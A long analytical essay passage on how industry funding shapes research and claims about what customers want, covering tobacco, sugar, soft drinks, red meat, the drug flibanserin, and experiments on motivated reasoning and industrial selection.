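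Adults were in a similar position. The Non-Smokers' Rights Association cites a 1982 British American Tobacco document on the Canadian market, according to which about 40% of smokers intended to quit and 1.8% had succeeded in 1981. Anyone who inferred preferences from sales alone would have counted the other 98% as satisfied, including those who wanted to quit.

*Tobacco industry research on smoking cessation* (Ling and Glantz, 2004) examined what American tobacco companies knew about quitting. Young adults had the highest rates of quitting without help, and marketers concentrated on winning them back. The companies also tried to deter quitting with products that appeared less addictive or more socially acceptable. Smokers expected "ultra low tar" cigarettes to help them stop, but those who smoked them were less likely to quit. Philip Morris recorded in an internal memo that low-tar smokers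 "say they'll quit more than smokers in general, but actually they quit less".

That is only a correlation, and people who have already failed to quit may be more likely to switch to low-tar brands. But R.J. Reynolds's Canadian affiliate described the target customer for its low-tar brand Vantage as extremely concerned about health and wanting to give up smoking.

Estimates of how many smokers want to quit vary widely. Ling and Glantz report 10% to 30% from the industry's own research. *Identifying misleading corporate narratives*, an analysis of Philip Morris International's recent publicity, cites research in four countries in which about 90% of smokers wanted to quit and regretted starting. Wording probably explains some of the gap, since a person can regret smoking for years without planning to stop this month. A company that wanted a low number could have got one by asking smokers about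 their plans to quit.

*Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation* (Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) found that the tobacco industry rarely used the words "personal responsibility" and preferred "freedom of choice". The companies used the phrase to appeal to liberty in advertising and lobbying, and to argue in court that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries. Until the early 2000s, the companies also denied that nicotine was addictive, though according to Ling and colleagues (2018) the companies had believed it was since the 1960s.

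On this evidence, the companies understood their customers but said otherwise. Their researchers asked smokers about regret, recorded the answers, and predicted that few would manage to quit.

People have "freedom of choice" about smoking in the sense that nobody forces them to start. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) goes further and models an addict as someone who takes up a habit knowing how it will change their later desires, and who finds it worthwhile anyway. On that view, a smoker who never quits may sincerely want to, but finds quitting worse than continuing. The model applies only if people foresee how the habit will change them, and Imperial's own research had found that teenagers didn't.

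A report in a company's files doesn't prove that the people who spoke for the company had read it. Project 16 was a set of interviews in two Ontario cities, so its "more than half" is weak evidence about smokers in general. And the documents that researchers quote most are the ones that plaintiffs and campaigners found useful. These are reasons to be careful about claiming what any particular executive knew. But it is still unlikely that the industry as a whole believed its customers were content, because the research on quitting ran for years, in several companies and two countries, and shaped the products they sold.

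The tobacco industry sometimes avoided research when it might not like the results. According to *The Policy Dystopia Model*, public relations consultants suggested that the Tobacco Institute, the American trade association, study how children saw smoking. The Institute decided against it because it doubted that the studies would produce the results it wanted. Imperial had asked teenagers much the same thing, but it used the answers to design advertising and would have lost money if they were misleading. The Tobacco Institute needed research to show to other people, so an unwelcome answer would have been worse for it than having no answer.

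A funding effect in what any company publishes about its users doesn't reliably show what its staff believe. They may know what customers want and regret, and use that knowledge to sell more.

### The sugar industry's review of 1967

The best-known case in food is less clear-cut than the tobacco cases. Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz described it in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), using the participants' letters. In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, commissioned Harvard nutrition scientists to review the evidence on diet and heart disease for $6,500, roughly $50,000 in 2016 dollars. The foundation set the review's objective, supplied articles for it and received drafts. The review named fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published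 it in 1967 without mentioning the foundation.

In *Was There Ever Really a "Sugar Conspiracy"?* (2018), the public health historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer argue that the sugar industry's payment did not turn science away from sugar, because most scientists were not moving toward blaming it. The Harvard scientists, like many other researchers, already thought fat was the main culprit. Industry funding was common in nutrition at the time, and journals did not yet expect authors to disclose it.

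Both accounts could be largely right. If the foundation picked scientists who already held a convenient opinion, it didn't need to corrupt them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this industrial selection. In a varied field, a company funds the researchers whose honest views and methods suit it, and doesn't interfere with their work. Those researchers then publish more and win promotion, so their approach spreads. The Harvard case involved more than selection, because the foundation also supplied material and read drafts. But given the historians' objection, the case is weak evidence that $6,500 changed the course of nutrition science.

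A less famous project is a better example of a funder keeping the answer to itself. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia and cancer* (2017), by Kearns, Dorie Apollonio and Glantz, describes rat experiments that the same trade group funded at the University of Birmingham from 1968. Early results suggested that gut bacteria helped sugar raise blood fats, and linked sugar to an enzyme that scientists then associated with bladder cancer. The researcher asked for money for another twelve weeks, but the group refused, and the results were never published. The Sugar Association, its successor, replied that the study was late and over budget, and that the group was reorganising at the time. That may be true, but a funder can nearly always find an ordinary reason to stop a project, so an outsider can learn little from a single cancelled study.

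### Sugary drinks

Counts of many studies are more informative than single cases. In *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (2007), Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk, 111 of which declared their funding. Among the experimental studies, none of those with only industry funding reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 37% of those with no industry funding. Across all types of article, the odds ratio for a favourable conclusion, comparing the same two funding groups, was 7.61 (confidence interval 1.27 to 45.73).

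The Nutrition Source, a Harvard website, reports the finding as "4-8 times more likely", which treats odds as if they were probabilities. If the independent articles had split evenly between favourable and unfavourable, an odds ratio of 7.61 would mean that about 88% of the industry-funded articles were favourable, or 1.8 times the share among independent ones.

*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias Regarding the Association between Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Weight Gain* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined systematic reviews, as Barnes and Bero had, and covered 17 reviews with 18 separate conclusions. Of the 12 conclusions by authors with no declared conflict, 10 held that sugary drinks could contribute to weight gain. Of the 6 by authors with food industry ties, 5 held that the evidence was insufficient. Authors with ties were five times as likely to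 reach that conclusion (confidence interval 1.3 to 19.3). Six conclusions is a tiny sample, but the direction matches the passive-smoking reviews, and again the authors were judging much the same evidence.

At the National Academies workshop where McKee spoke, Laura Schmidt cited larger ratios, from analyses in which industry-sponsored studies were 32.7 and 57.3 times more likely to find no increased risk of diabetes from sugary drinks. The 32.7 comes from a 2016 analysis by Dean Schillinger and colleagues of 60 studies on obesity and diabetes. Of the 26 studies with industry ties, 25 found no link, compared with 1 of the 34 independent studies. The difference is large, but the exact ratio depends on that one independent study. If two had found no link, the ratio would be about 16.

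The number's meaning seems to have changed as people repeated it. The Nutrition Source credits the National Academies with finding that industry-sponsored studies in general are "about 30 times more likely" to report statistically significant findings in the sponsor's favour. If that figure comes from Schmidt's 32.7, as seems likely, it originally applied only to sugary drinks, where sponsors benefited from null results, and the general claim is an exaggeration.

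### Research that points to another cause

Schmidt also described how Coca-Cola funded research on exercise. Between 2008 and 2016, 389 articles in 169 journals acknowledged the company's support, and most of them, according to Schmidt, attributed the obesity epidemic to inactivity. There is good evidence that exercise helps people keep weight off after they lose it, but less evidence that inactivity makes them gain it. Someone who read only the exercise studies could learn accurate information about exercise and still be mistaken about soft drinks.

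Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "industrial distraction" for when companies promote research that suggests another cause for the harm their products do. The research can be real and even important, and misleads only by shifting attention to that other cause. Tobacco companies, for example, promoted research on asbestos, which does cause lung cancer. Companies often present their customers as the other cause. Fossil fuel companies sponsored work on personal carbon footprints, and Facebook argued in a study that its users were more responsible for polarisation than its algorithm was.

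The usual ways of measuring the funding effect do not detect bias in the choice of question, because a sponsored study of exercise may reach the same conclusion as an independent one. The bias lies in how many such studies exist, and detecting it requires counting the questions a company pays to have answered and looking for the ones that are missing. The Nutrition Source reports that industry-funded nutrition studies more often examine single nutrients than whole diets, which suits companies whose packaging advertises added vitamins.

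Food companies can also spend heavily on the questions they prefer. Schmidt cited an estimate that in 2009 the US government spent about $1.5 billion on nutrition research and the food industry spent $60 billion. Much of the industry's money probably went to product development, which has little to do with health, so the ratio overstates the imbalance in nutrition science.

After *The New York Times* reported on the exercise research in 2015, Coca-Cola published a list of what it had funded. Paulo Serôdio, Martin McKee and David Stuckler checked the list in *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?* (2018) and found that it named only 42 of the 907 researchers whose articles acknowledged the company's money, or fewer than 5%. (The workshop summary gives this as 5% of the studies.) They could run this check only because the researchers had disclosed the funding in their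 articles, so nobody can run it on research that stays inside a company.

### The mixed evidence from nutrition as a whole

Sugary drinks may be an extreme case. In *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016), Nicholas Chartres, Alice Fabbri and Lisa Bero pooled eight papers on nutrition research more broadly. They found favourable conclusions 1.31 times as often in industry-sponsored studies as in other studies, but the difference was not statistically significant because the confidence interval, 0.99 to 1.72, just includes 1. They had too little data to say whether sponsorship affected the studies' results, as opposed to the wording of their conclusions, and wrote that their findings suggest a funding effect but do not establish one.

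That is weaker support than most accounts of food industry bias imply, but the estimate is almost the same as Cochrane's 1.34 for drugs and devices. There are fewer data on nutrition, but so far no sign that the effect is smaller. The effect plausibly varies a great deal within the field, because a soft-drink maker facing a tax has much more to lose from a bad result than a walnut grower does, and an average over both will hide the difference.

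Gary Sacks and colleagues (2020) found a much wider gap in articles published in ten leading nutrition journals in 2018. Of the articles with food industry involvement, 55.6% reported findings favourable to the industry, compared with 9.7% of the others. Most of that gap could come from the choice of topic. A yogurt company will pay for studies of yogurt, while an independent team may be studying famine, and its findings can't favour yogurt.

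Independent researchers can be biased by their own commitments. Mark Cope and David Allison (2010) coined the term "white hat bias" for distortion in the service of a good cause. They found that most papers citing two studies of soft drinks and weight overstated the results. Allison had received food industry funding, so he had an interest in the claim, but anyone can check it against the papers. Such bias would widen the gap between sponsored and independent findings, and part of that gap would then come from errors in the independent studies. It can't easily explain the gap in the passive-smoking reviews, where later evidence supported most of the independent ones.

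The most recent large comparison, *Industry study sponsorship and conflicts of interest* (López-Moreno, Fresán and colleagues, 2025), reviewed 44 clinical trials of unprocessed red meat, 29 of which had links to the meat industry.

| Effect of red meat on cardiovascular risk | Trials with industry links | Independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral | 23 | 4 |
| Unfavourable | 0 | 11 |

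Few of the industry trials found that red meat was good for the heart. Most found no difference, which is enough for a meat producer. The choice of comparator can produce that result, because red meat will look better next to white bread than next to beans. A small or short trial can also produce it, because such a trial will often miss a real harm. A drug company that runs a weak trial risks failing to show that its drug works. A company that wants to show that its product does no harm has an incentive to run one, because a weaker study is more likely to find no effect.

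## Flibanserin: a drug company's claims about what patients want

Flibanserin, sold as Addyi, is a daily pill for women who are distressed by low sexual desire. The FDA rejected it in 2010 and again in 2013, then approved it in 2015 based on the same three main trials of its benefit. Between the second rejection and the approval, the drug's owner backed a public campaign about what women wanted. Tobacco and sugar companies mostly argued about their products' effects on people, but the dispute over flibanserin was also about whether patients wanted the drug and what risks they would accept for it. This makes it a closer parallel to a technology company's claims about its users.

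Flibanserin is prescribed for hypoactive sexual desire disorder (HSDD). Perrone (2025) reports in *Female libido pill gets expanded approval for menopause by FDA* that doctors are supposed to rule out relationship problems, illness and depression before prescribing anything for the condition. Some psychologists, however, argue that low desire isn't a medical problem at all.

### Two rejections and a change of endpoint

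The German company Boehringer Ingelheim applied for approval of flibanserin, a drug meant to treat low desire in women, in October 2009. The primary endpoints in its first two main trials were the number of "satisfying sexual events" a woman had each month and her level of desire, which she rated every day in an electronic diary. Women on flibanserin had more satisfying events than women on placebo, but their desire ratings did not improve significantly more in either trial. The FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously that the risks exceeded the benefits, as Jensen recounts, and the agency turned the drug down in August 2010.

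The trials had also used a questionnaire, the Female Sexual Function Index. Two of its questions ask a woman to rate how often and how strongly she felt desire over the past four weeks. Flibanserin did beat the placebo on those questions. A later trial used them in place of the diary as a primary endpoint, and succeeded. Sprout Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that had bought the rights to the drug, reapplied in 2013.

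Academics had developed the questionnaire years earlier, and the later trial named it as an endpoint in advance. The company therefore wasn't simply picking the best number afterwards, though changing an endpoint after seeing which one worked invites suspicion. The FDA had a different objection. In its second rejection letter, which it released with Chang's *Clinical Memorandum* (2015), the agency doubted that the two questions captured what women meant by desire. Sprout had tested this in two small studies, where 10 of 15 women and 16 of 30 women said the questions covered all their problems with desire. The FDA also noted that satisfying events rose along with desire when desire was measured by the questionnaire, but not when it was measured by the diary. It recommended trying a shorter recall period, such as 24 hours.

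The FDA accepted that flibanserin had some effect. About 10 percentage points more women responded to it than to placebo. The agency was not convinced that this benefit outweighed the sedation, low blood pressure and fainting, which alcohol could make worse. Sprout had tested the drug with alcohol in 25 people, 23 of them men.

The letter misstated the share of injury reports linked to sedation, giving 74% for the drug and 37% for placebo. A month after the approval, Chang, an FDA team leader, corrected these figures to 21% and 6%. The corrected percentages are much lower, but the share on the drug is 3.5 times the share on placebo, rather than twice.

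### Even the Score

After the second rejection, Sprout helped fund Even the Score, a coalition that presented the lack of a drug for women as sex discrimination. Its best-known claim was that men had 26 drugs for sexual problems and women had none. The Scientist's *FDA to Address Female Sexual Dysfunction* reports that a slightly earlier version of the claim was based on six types of drug, sold under 25 names and formulations. The Hastings Center's *The Score is Even* disputes that there were ever 26. Six types for men and none for women is still a gap, but the men's drugs mostly treat erectile dysfunction or low testosterone, so they don't show that the FDA had applied a lower standard to drugs for low desire in men.

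The campaign divided women's groups. The National Organization for Women supported the drug, but the National Women's Health Network, which takes no money from drug companies, told the FDA that it had been right to refuse approval. The network's director, Cynthia Pearson, described Even the Score to The BMJ as "a slick pharmaceuticals campaign masquerading as a grassroots feminist movement".

Meanwhile the FDA had begun a programme called Patient-Focused Drug Development, a series of at least 20 public meetings at which patients would describe their illness and what they wanted from treatment. One meeting, in October 2014, was about female sexual dysfunction. Sprout's chief executive welcomed it as a way to bring "the patient voice forward".

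About 50 patients and patient representatives came in person, and about 30 more took part online. FDA's *The Voice of the Patient* (2015) summarises what they said. Many said they had once had a satisfying sex life but had lost all interest in sex, and they described daily distress and damage to their relationships. One woman recalled being somewhere beautiful with the man she loved and feeling that her body was "like a shell with nothing inside". Others thought that desire naturally varies, or that counselling should come before drugs.

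In the same report, the FDA acknowledged that the participants may not represent all women with the condition. Those who came in person seemed to have had more specialist care than most patients and to know more about drug development. Some disclosed that someone else had paid for their travel. The FDA did not identify the funders, and because disclosure was voluntary, the report does not show how many women had such help.

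Several women said that feeling desire mattered to them whether or not it led to a satisfying event. That is a good reason to measure desire, but it doesn't favour the questionnaire over the diary. The next day, experts convened by the FDA settled on endpoints in line with those in the flibanserin trials, according to Pink Sheet's *A New Dawn For Female Sex Dysfunction Drugs*.

### Approval, and what the drug does

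In June 2015 a new panel of advisers voted 18 to 6 for approval with safety restrictions, and the FDA approved flibanserin that August for premenopausal women. BioSpace's *Sprout's Female Libido Drug Brings Up More FDA Dissent and Men-Oriented Testing* reports that at least three of the agency's reviewers had recommended rejection. The director of the responsible division cited the lack of any similar drug for women. Within days, Valeant Pharmaceuticals agreed to buy Sprout for $1 billion.

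*Efficacy and safety of flibanserin for the treatment of hypoactive sexual desire* (Jaspers, Feys and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest account of the drug's effects. It pools five published and three unpublished trials, which included 5,914 women in total.

| Outcome | Flibanserin compared with placebo |
|---|---|
| Satisfying sexual events | 0.49 more per month |
| Desire on the questionnaire (scale of 1.2 to 6) | 0.27 points higher |
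| Dizziness | 4.0 times as frequent |
| Sleepiness | 4.0 times as frequent |
| Nausea | 2.4 times as frequent |
| Fatigue | 1.6 times as frequent |
| Leaving the trial because of side effects | 2.2 times as frequent |

Women's average rating of their overall improvement fell between "minimal" and "no change", and Jaspers and colleagues graded the quality of the evidence as very low. With all the trials combined, the diary measure of desire showed a statistically significant improvement, but of less than 2 points on an 84-point scale. So there was an effect on the original endpoint, but it was too small to show up reliably in a single trial until the endpoint was changed.

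An average gain of half an event a month could mean that nearly all women gain a little or that a few gain a lot, and the 10-point difference in responders fits the second possibility. Regulators can reasonably disagree about such a drug. Health Canada's *Regulatory Decision Summary for ADDYI*, for instance, concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks for premenopausal women with HSDD.

The FDA at first told women on flibanserin not to drink at all. It put the alcohol risk in a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label, and required prescribers to complete special training. New studies later showed that this was stricter than necessary. Sprout asked the agency to remove the boxed warning about alcohol, but the agency refused. In an April 2019 order, reproduced in American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Orders Important Safety Labeling Changes for Addyi*, it instead told women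 to stop drinking at least two hours before taking the pill or to skip that night's dose. Pink Sheet (2019) reports that the FDA also dropped the special restrictions on prescribing. In September 2019 the agency told Sprout to withdraw a press release about drinking while on the drug, according to Brennan (2019) in *FDA Tells Company to Pull Press Release on Drinking With Female Libido*.

In December 2025 the FDA extended the approval to postmenopausal women up to age 65. The supporting trials were published in 2014 and 2017, according to NEJM Clinician.

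Sales never reached what investors had expected. The alcohol warning, the price and the restrictions on prescribing all discouraged buyers, so the low sales don't prove critics' view that women didn't want the drug. High cigarette sales were a similarly poor guide to what smokers wanted.

### Speaking through patients

Bennett Holman and Sally Geislar's *Sex Drugs and Corporate Ventriloquism* (2018) uses the flibanserin case to test a popular remedy for industry bias: involving citizens who have a stake in the research, so that the company's priorities aren't the only ones that count. Holman and Geislar argue that companies can co-opt such schemes. The term "corporate ventriloquism," from earlier work on the coal industry, describes a company promoting its message through people or groups who appear to speak for themselves.

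A company can shape patient testimony without anyone lying or changing what patients say, if it helps the patients who support its case to speak. Women who badly wanted a drug had a reason to travel to the meeting and an organised campaign encouraging them to go. Women who had stopped taking flibanserin because it made them dizzy had neither, nor did women who had never thought of their level of desire as a disorder. This is industrial selection applied to witnesses instead of scientists. A software company also chooses which users to interview and what to ask them.

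Holman and Geislar evaluate such policies with Holman's model of an "asymmetric arms race", in which reformers introduce a safeguard, companies find a way round it, and reformers respond with another. The race is asymmetric because companies have far more money to spend. A rule that would work well if companies didn't adapt to it may therefore do little good, or even help them, once they do. On this view, the FDA's mistake was to invite patients' input without considering who could afford to organize it.

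The campaign's history fits the argument. Even the Score had promised to be there "every step of the way" to equality in sexual health, but The Hastings Center found that the campaign posted nothing on its website after a video celebrating the approval, and that the site later disappeared. The slogan remained in use. In July 2026 Maxbauer still put the score at 26 to 1 in a women's magazine article, *26 Drugs for Men, 1 for Women*, although the FDA had approved a second drug for low desire in women, an injection, in 2019.

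It is harder to show that the campaign changed the FDA's decision. Sprout had also submitted new safety studies, and the agency rejected the charge of gender discrimination, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Approves Addyi, Rejects Gender Discrimination Claims* (2015). The rhetoric scholar Judy Segal, who attended the patient meeting as an observer, describes persuasion at work "on, and then by, the FDA" in *Sex, drugs, and rhetoric* (2018). Her account makes influence plausible, but the agency might have approved the drug without the campaign.

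Many of the women who testified would object to the word "ventriloquism", because it implies that someone else was speaking through them when they were describing their own lives. In Healio's *Female patients demand 'equal time' in development of sexual dysfunction therapies* (2015), Susan Davis, a women's health researcher at Monash University, said that low desire distresses some women and is not an invention of drug companies. In one survey that the FDA cites, 12% of American women reported a sexual problem that distressed them. Paying a woman's bus fare doesn't make her account of her marriage false, and patients who can't afford to travel won't be heard unless somebody else pays.

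The critics also make claims about what women want. Impact Ethics' *Flibanserin and Feminism* (2015) accuses Sprout of having "paraded women before the FDA" and holds that low libido isn't a medical problem unless a disease or a medicine causes it. A woman who disagrees about her own case could fairly say that this view, too, overrides her account of herself.

Both sides are partly right. The testimony is strong evidence that some women suffer from low desire and want treatment, but weak evidence of how many do, since a campaign could find a few dozen such women whether they were common or rare. It provides almost no evidence about whether women would accept flibanserin's higher risk of dizziness and sleepiness in return for an average of half an extra satisfying sexual event a month. Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz, two physicians whose editorial MDedge adapted, accepted that these women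 need good treatments but wanted approvals to rest on adequate evidence.

### Calculating what patients would accept

Patient-preference studies are a more systematic way to find out which trade-offs patients would accept. Researchers describe treatments by a few attributes, such as the size of the benefit and the chance of each side effect. They then vary these and ask people to choose, usually between two options at a time. This common design is called a discrete-choice experiment. After each person has made perhaps ten choices, a statistical model estimates how much weight people gave each attribute. *Structured risk benefit and flibanserin* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2015) argued that a structured comparison might have helped to explain the approval, because the drug's benefits and risks are so different in kind.

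In the simplest model, each treatment has a value *V*, which is the sum of its attributes multiplied by their weights. If the alternative is no treatment, with a value of 0, the share of people who choose the treatment is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*V*))

Suppose a company surveys women about a pill like flibanserin. The numbers are invented. Each extra satisfying event per month is worth +1.0, and each additional 10 percentage points of risk of dizziness or sleepiness is worth −0.2. The pill provides half an event and adds 10 points of risk, so

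*V* = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the share choosing the pill is 57%

The company can also calculate the largest risk worth taking for a benefit of half an event. That maximum is 25 points, and the pill's risk is 10, so the pill looks comfortably acceptable.

Now add the rule against alcohol, which the survey left out, and let its weight be −0.6:

*V* = 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.3, and the share falls to 43%

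The largest acceptable risk drops from 25 points to none, because giving up alcohol already outweighs the benefit. Every woman in the first survey may have answered honestly, and the analysis contains no error. The company got a majority by not asking about the alcohol restriction, which women taking the drug would have to live with.

The average can also mislead. Suppose half the women don't drink, so the alcohol rule has a weight of 0 for them and −1.2 for the other half. Then 57% of the non-drinkers and 29% of the drinkers would choose the pill, and the overall share would still be about 43%. A regulator who saw only the overall figure might refuse a drug that many non-drinkers want, and a company that recruited mainly non-drinkers could report that most women want it.

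Other design choices also matter. A survey can describe the benefit as "restored desire" or as half an additional satisfying sexual event a month. It can compare the pill with no treatment or with counselling. If it leaves out the option of taking neither treatment, everyone will appear to want one of them. And because the choices are hypothetical, people may accept a risk in the survey that they would refuse when deciding whether to take the drug.

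The FDA's main guidance on these studies, issued in 2016, covers medical devices. The agency recommends that the sample represent the patients who would use the product, that the survey include the critical benefits, harms and uncertainties, and that researchers check whether people understood the questions. It also recommends looking for differences between groups of patients instead of relying on an average. A company that followed this advice would find it hard to justify leaving out the alcohol rule. In 2024 the agency proposed a revised version that covers a device's whole commercial life. For drugs, it covers patients' views in separate guidance on patient-focused development and on weighing benefits against risks.

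The device guidance lets companies run the studies themselves and makes submitting them voluntary, so a company has little reason to submit a study in which patients rejected its product. The FDA has occasionally paid for its own studies. When it approved an implanted device for obesity in 2015, it considered a survey it had sponsored, which found that some patients would accept the risks for the expected weight loss.

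Nobody appears to have tested whether sponsored preference studies favour the sponsor, using a comparison like the one in the Cochrane review of clinical trials. Sponsors have clear opportunities to influence the results, but the size of any funding effect is unknown. Measuring it would take pairs of studies on the same treatment, one by the maker and one by an independent team. The lists of attributes in each study might be the most informative thing to compare.

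## How honest people reach the answer that pays them

The record of drug trials and nutrition studies shows which results favoured a sponsor, but seldom whether the researchers believed what they wrote. Economists and psychologists have studied that question in the laboratory by giving volunteers a financial reason to prefer one answer and checking whether it changes their judgement. When it does, the cause may be motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants.

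### Two sides of one lawsuit

In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review experiments that they and their colleagues based on a real Texas court case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Volunteers worked in pairs, one on each side. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that the other had the same information. Each then privately predicted what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for getting close. Afterwards the pair tried to settle the case for real money, and court costs mounted while they failed to agree.

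In the best-known version, from 1995, the experimenters varied when people learned which side they were on. In pairs who knew before they read the testimony, the plaintiff's prediction was on average about $18,600 higher than the defendant's, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. Other pairs learned their sides after reading the testimony, just before predicting. Their predictions differed by only about $6,900, and 6% failed to settle.

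Everyone had the same stake in the case by the time they made a prediction, so wishful thinking at that moment would affect both groups and might explain the $6,900. The other $11,700 or so must come from how people read the testimony when they already knew their side. In a related test, the experimenters asked people to rate eight arguments for each side as a neutral person would, and people rated their own side's arguments as more important. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information.

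The bias persisted even though people earned money for accurate predictions and lost money when they disagreed. Warning them about the bias in advance led them to expect it in their opponents but barely changed their own predictions. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. *Debiasing Biased Litigants* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that this cut the gap between the two sides' predictions from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. There were only 49 pairs, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

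Legal training doesn't seem to prevent self-serving bias. Earlier studies found that lawyers and law students who represent a client are prone, on average, to overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness, according to Stark and Milyavsky, who ran a later lawsuit experiment with 468 students at twelve American law schools. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, in which teachers' unions and school boards each named the districts they considered comparable to their own. The unions tended to name districts that paid more, which is another example of choosing a comparator that favours one's own side, although both sides could have defended their lists.

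### Advising a client for a commission

An adviser, unlike a plaintiff, is supposed to work out what is good for somebody else, which is closer to what a company does when it decides what its users want. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen ran an experiment in which advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned about the commission before they compared the investments, and others only afterward.

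Advisers who knew about the commission from the start recommended the investment that paid it more often than advisers who learned about it after forming an opinion. Greed alone can't explain this, because every adviser knew about the commission when making the recommendation, and anyone willing to recommend an investment just for the money could have done so in either group. The difference has to come from the opinions they formed beforehand. An adviser who sees the commission first can come to believe that the investment that pays it is better, and then recommend it with a clear conscience. After deciding that the other investment is better for the client, an adviser can earn the commission only by going against their own judgement, which many people won't do.

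This makes the experiment a direct test of whether people judge another person's interests in a way that serves their own. The lawsuit volunteers were predicting a fact, the judge's award. Whether a client is better off with a safer investment or one that pays more on average depends instead on how the client feels about risk, which the adviser has to guess. A product manager who asks whether users would rather have a quick answer or a longer conversation is making the same sort of guess, with more room to pick the convenient answer.

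Another possible explanation is that people give more weight to whatever they hear first. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also let advisers choose the order in which they received the two pieces of information. Across experiments with more than 9,000 participants, about 30% preferred to judge the options before seeing the commission, and more than 40% preferred to see the commission first, even at some cost to themselves. Many people therefore seem to have some idea of how the order affects their judgement. This complicates the picture of the honest but biased adviser, because advisers who choose to see the commission first contribute to their own bias.

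The stakes in these experiments were small, and the advisers had no career that depended on the answer. A company's researchers do, and they are also nearly always in the position of the advisers who knew first. They know which result would please their managers before they choose what to measure, so a company has no natural equivalent of the group that judged before it had a stake. (Telling the client about the commission is a different remedy, and in some experiments on disclosure it made the advice worse.)

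### A biased field of unbiased researchers

Unlike motivated reasoning, industrial selection doesn't require anyone's judgement to be distorted. It may explain the sugar industry's choice of Harvard scientists. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) opens with a disaster in heart medicine and shows how such selection can bias a whole field.

In the late 1970s cardiologists hoped to prevent heart attacks with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs sometimes made the irregularity worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. Lown's group treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by how many people died. The researchers Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the irregular beats went away. A trial could measure this in days or weeks, whereas counting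 deaths took years and cost far more.

Drug companies funded the researchers with the quicker method. They organised a conference on how the FDA should evaluate such drugs and had Morganroth chair it. One speaker there called measuring cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive". When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled the contracts. They didn't need to argue with anyone, because the researchers they kept funding published a great deal, wrote the textbooks and sat on FDA panels. The quick method became the default even for researchers with no industry money. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens, if not hundreds, of thousands of people.

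Morganroth advocated the same method before and after receiving company money. Researchers like this could truthfully say that they didn't hold their views because industry paid them, since industry paid them because they held those views. Sceptics might still suspect that the money had some unconscious effect, so Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which it can't have any:

1. Twenty researchers choose between giving no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. In each round, they test whichever option they currently think is better. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
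2. Researchers have different methods of deciding what counts as a success, so the same drug can have a different success rate in different hands. The model draws each person's rates from a bell curve centred on the true ones.
3. Some researchers are more productive than others. At the start, each runs between 50 and 100 trials a round.
4. In each round there is a 2% chance that somebody leaves. The replacement learns a method from one of the existing researchers, and is more likely to learn from those who run more trials.
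5. A company looks for researchers whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as 3 percentage points. It pays for extra trials by these people, say 20 or 100 a round, and asks for nothing in return.

With this funding, the simulated researchers were less likely to settle on the better drug, and larger grants reduced the chance further. The company had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because it could not then favor one method over another. Differences in method also led researchers to the wrong choice without a company in the model, and many of those runs ended with all twenty using the worse drug.

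In a smaller example with invented numbers, ten researchers each test the drug on 100 patients a year and pool their data. Everybody agrees that 50% of patients do well without it. The drug succeeds in 40% of patients by the strict method that six of the researchers use, and in 55% by the lenient method that the other four use. The pooled success rate is 46%, so the field rightly rejects the drug.

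Now the company pays for each of the four lenient researchers to study 200 more patients a year. They contribute 1,200 patients to the pool and the strict researchers contribute 600, so the pooled rate rises to 50%, the same as with no treatment. Then a strict researcher retires. If newcomers learn from colleagues in proportion to the number of patients each one studies, the replacement has a 71% chance of learning the lenient method (1,200 out of 1,700), compared with 44% without the company's funding. If the newcomer does learn the lenient method and the company funds them too, the pooled rate rises to 51% and the drug appears to work, even though nobody has changed their method or misreported a result.

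Holman and Bruner added a public funder to the model to test public money as a countermeasure. When this funder supported the most productive researchers, it made the problem worse, because the company's grants had made the researchers it favoured more productive. Public money helped when the funder ignored company-funded trials in judging who was productive.

A model like this can show that a process is possible, but not how common it is. Holman and Bruner accept that the researchers in the heart-drug case also had conflicts of interest, but don't think these were the main cause. Many industry-funded researchers played leading roles in the trial that exposed the danger, which supports Holman and Bruner's view because it would be hard to explain if the money had corrupted those researchers.

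### Promoting the teams whose numbers rise

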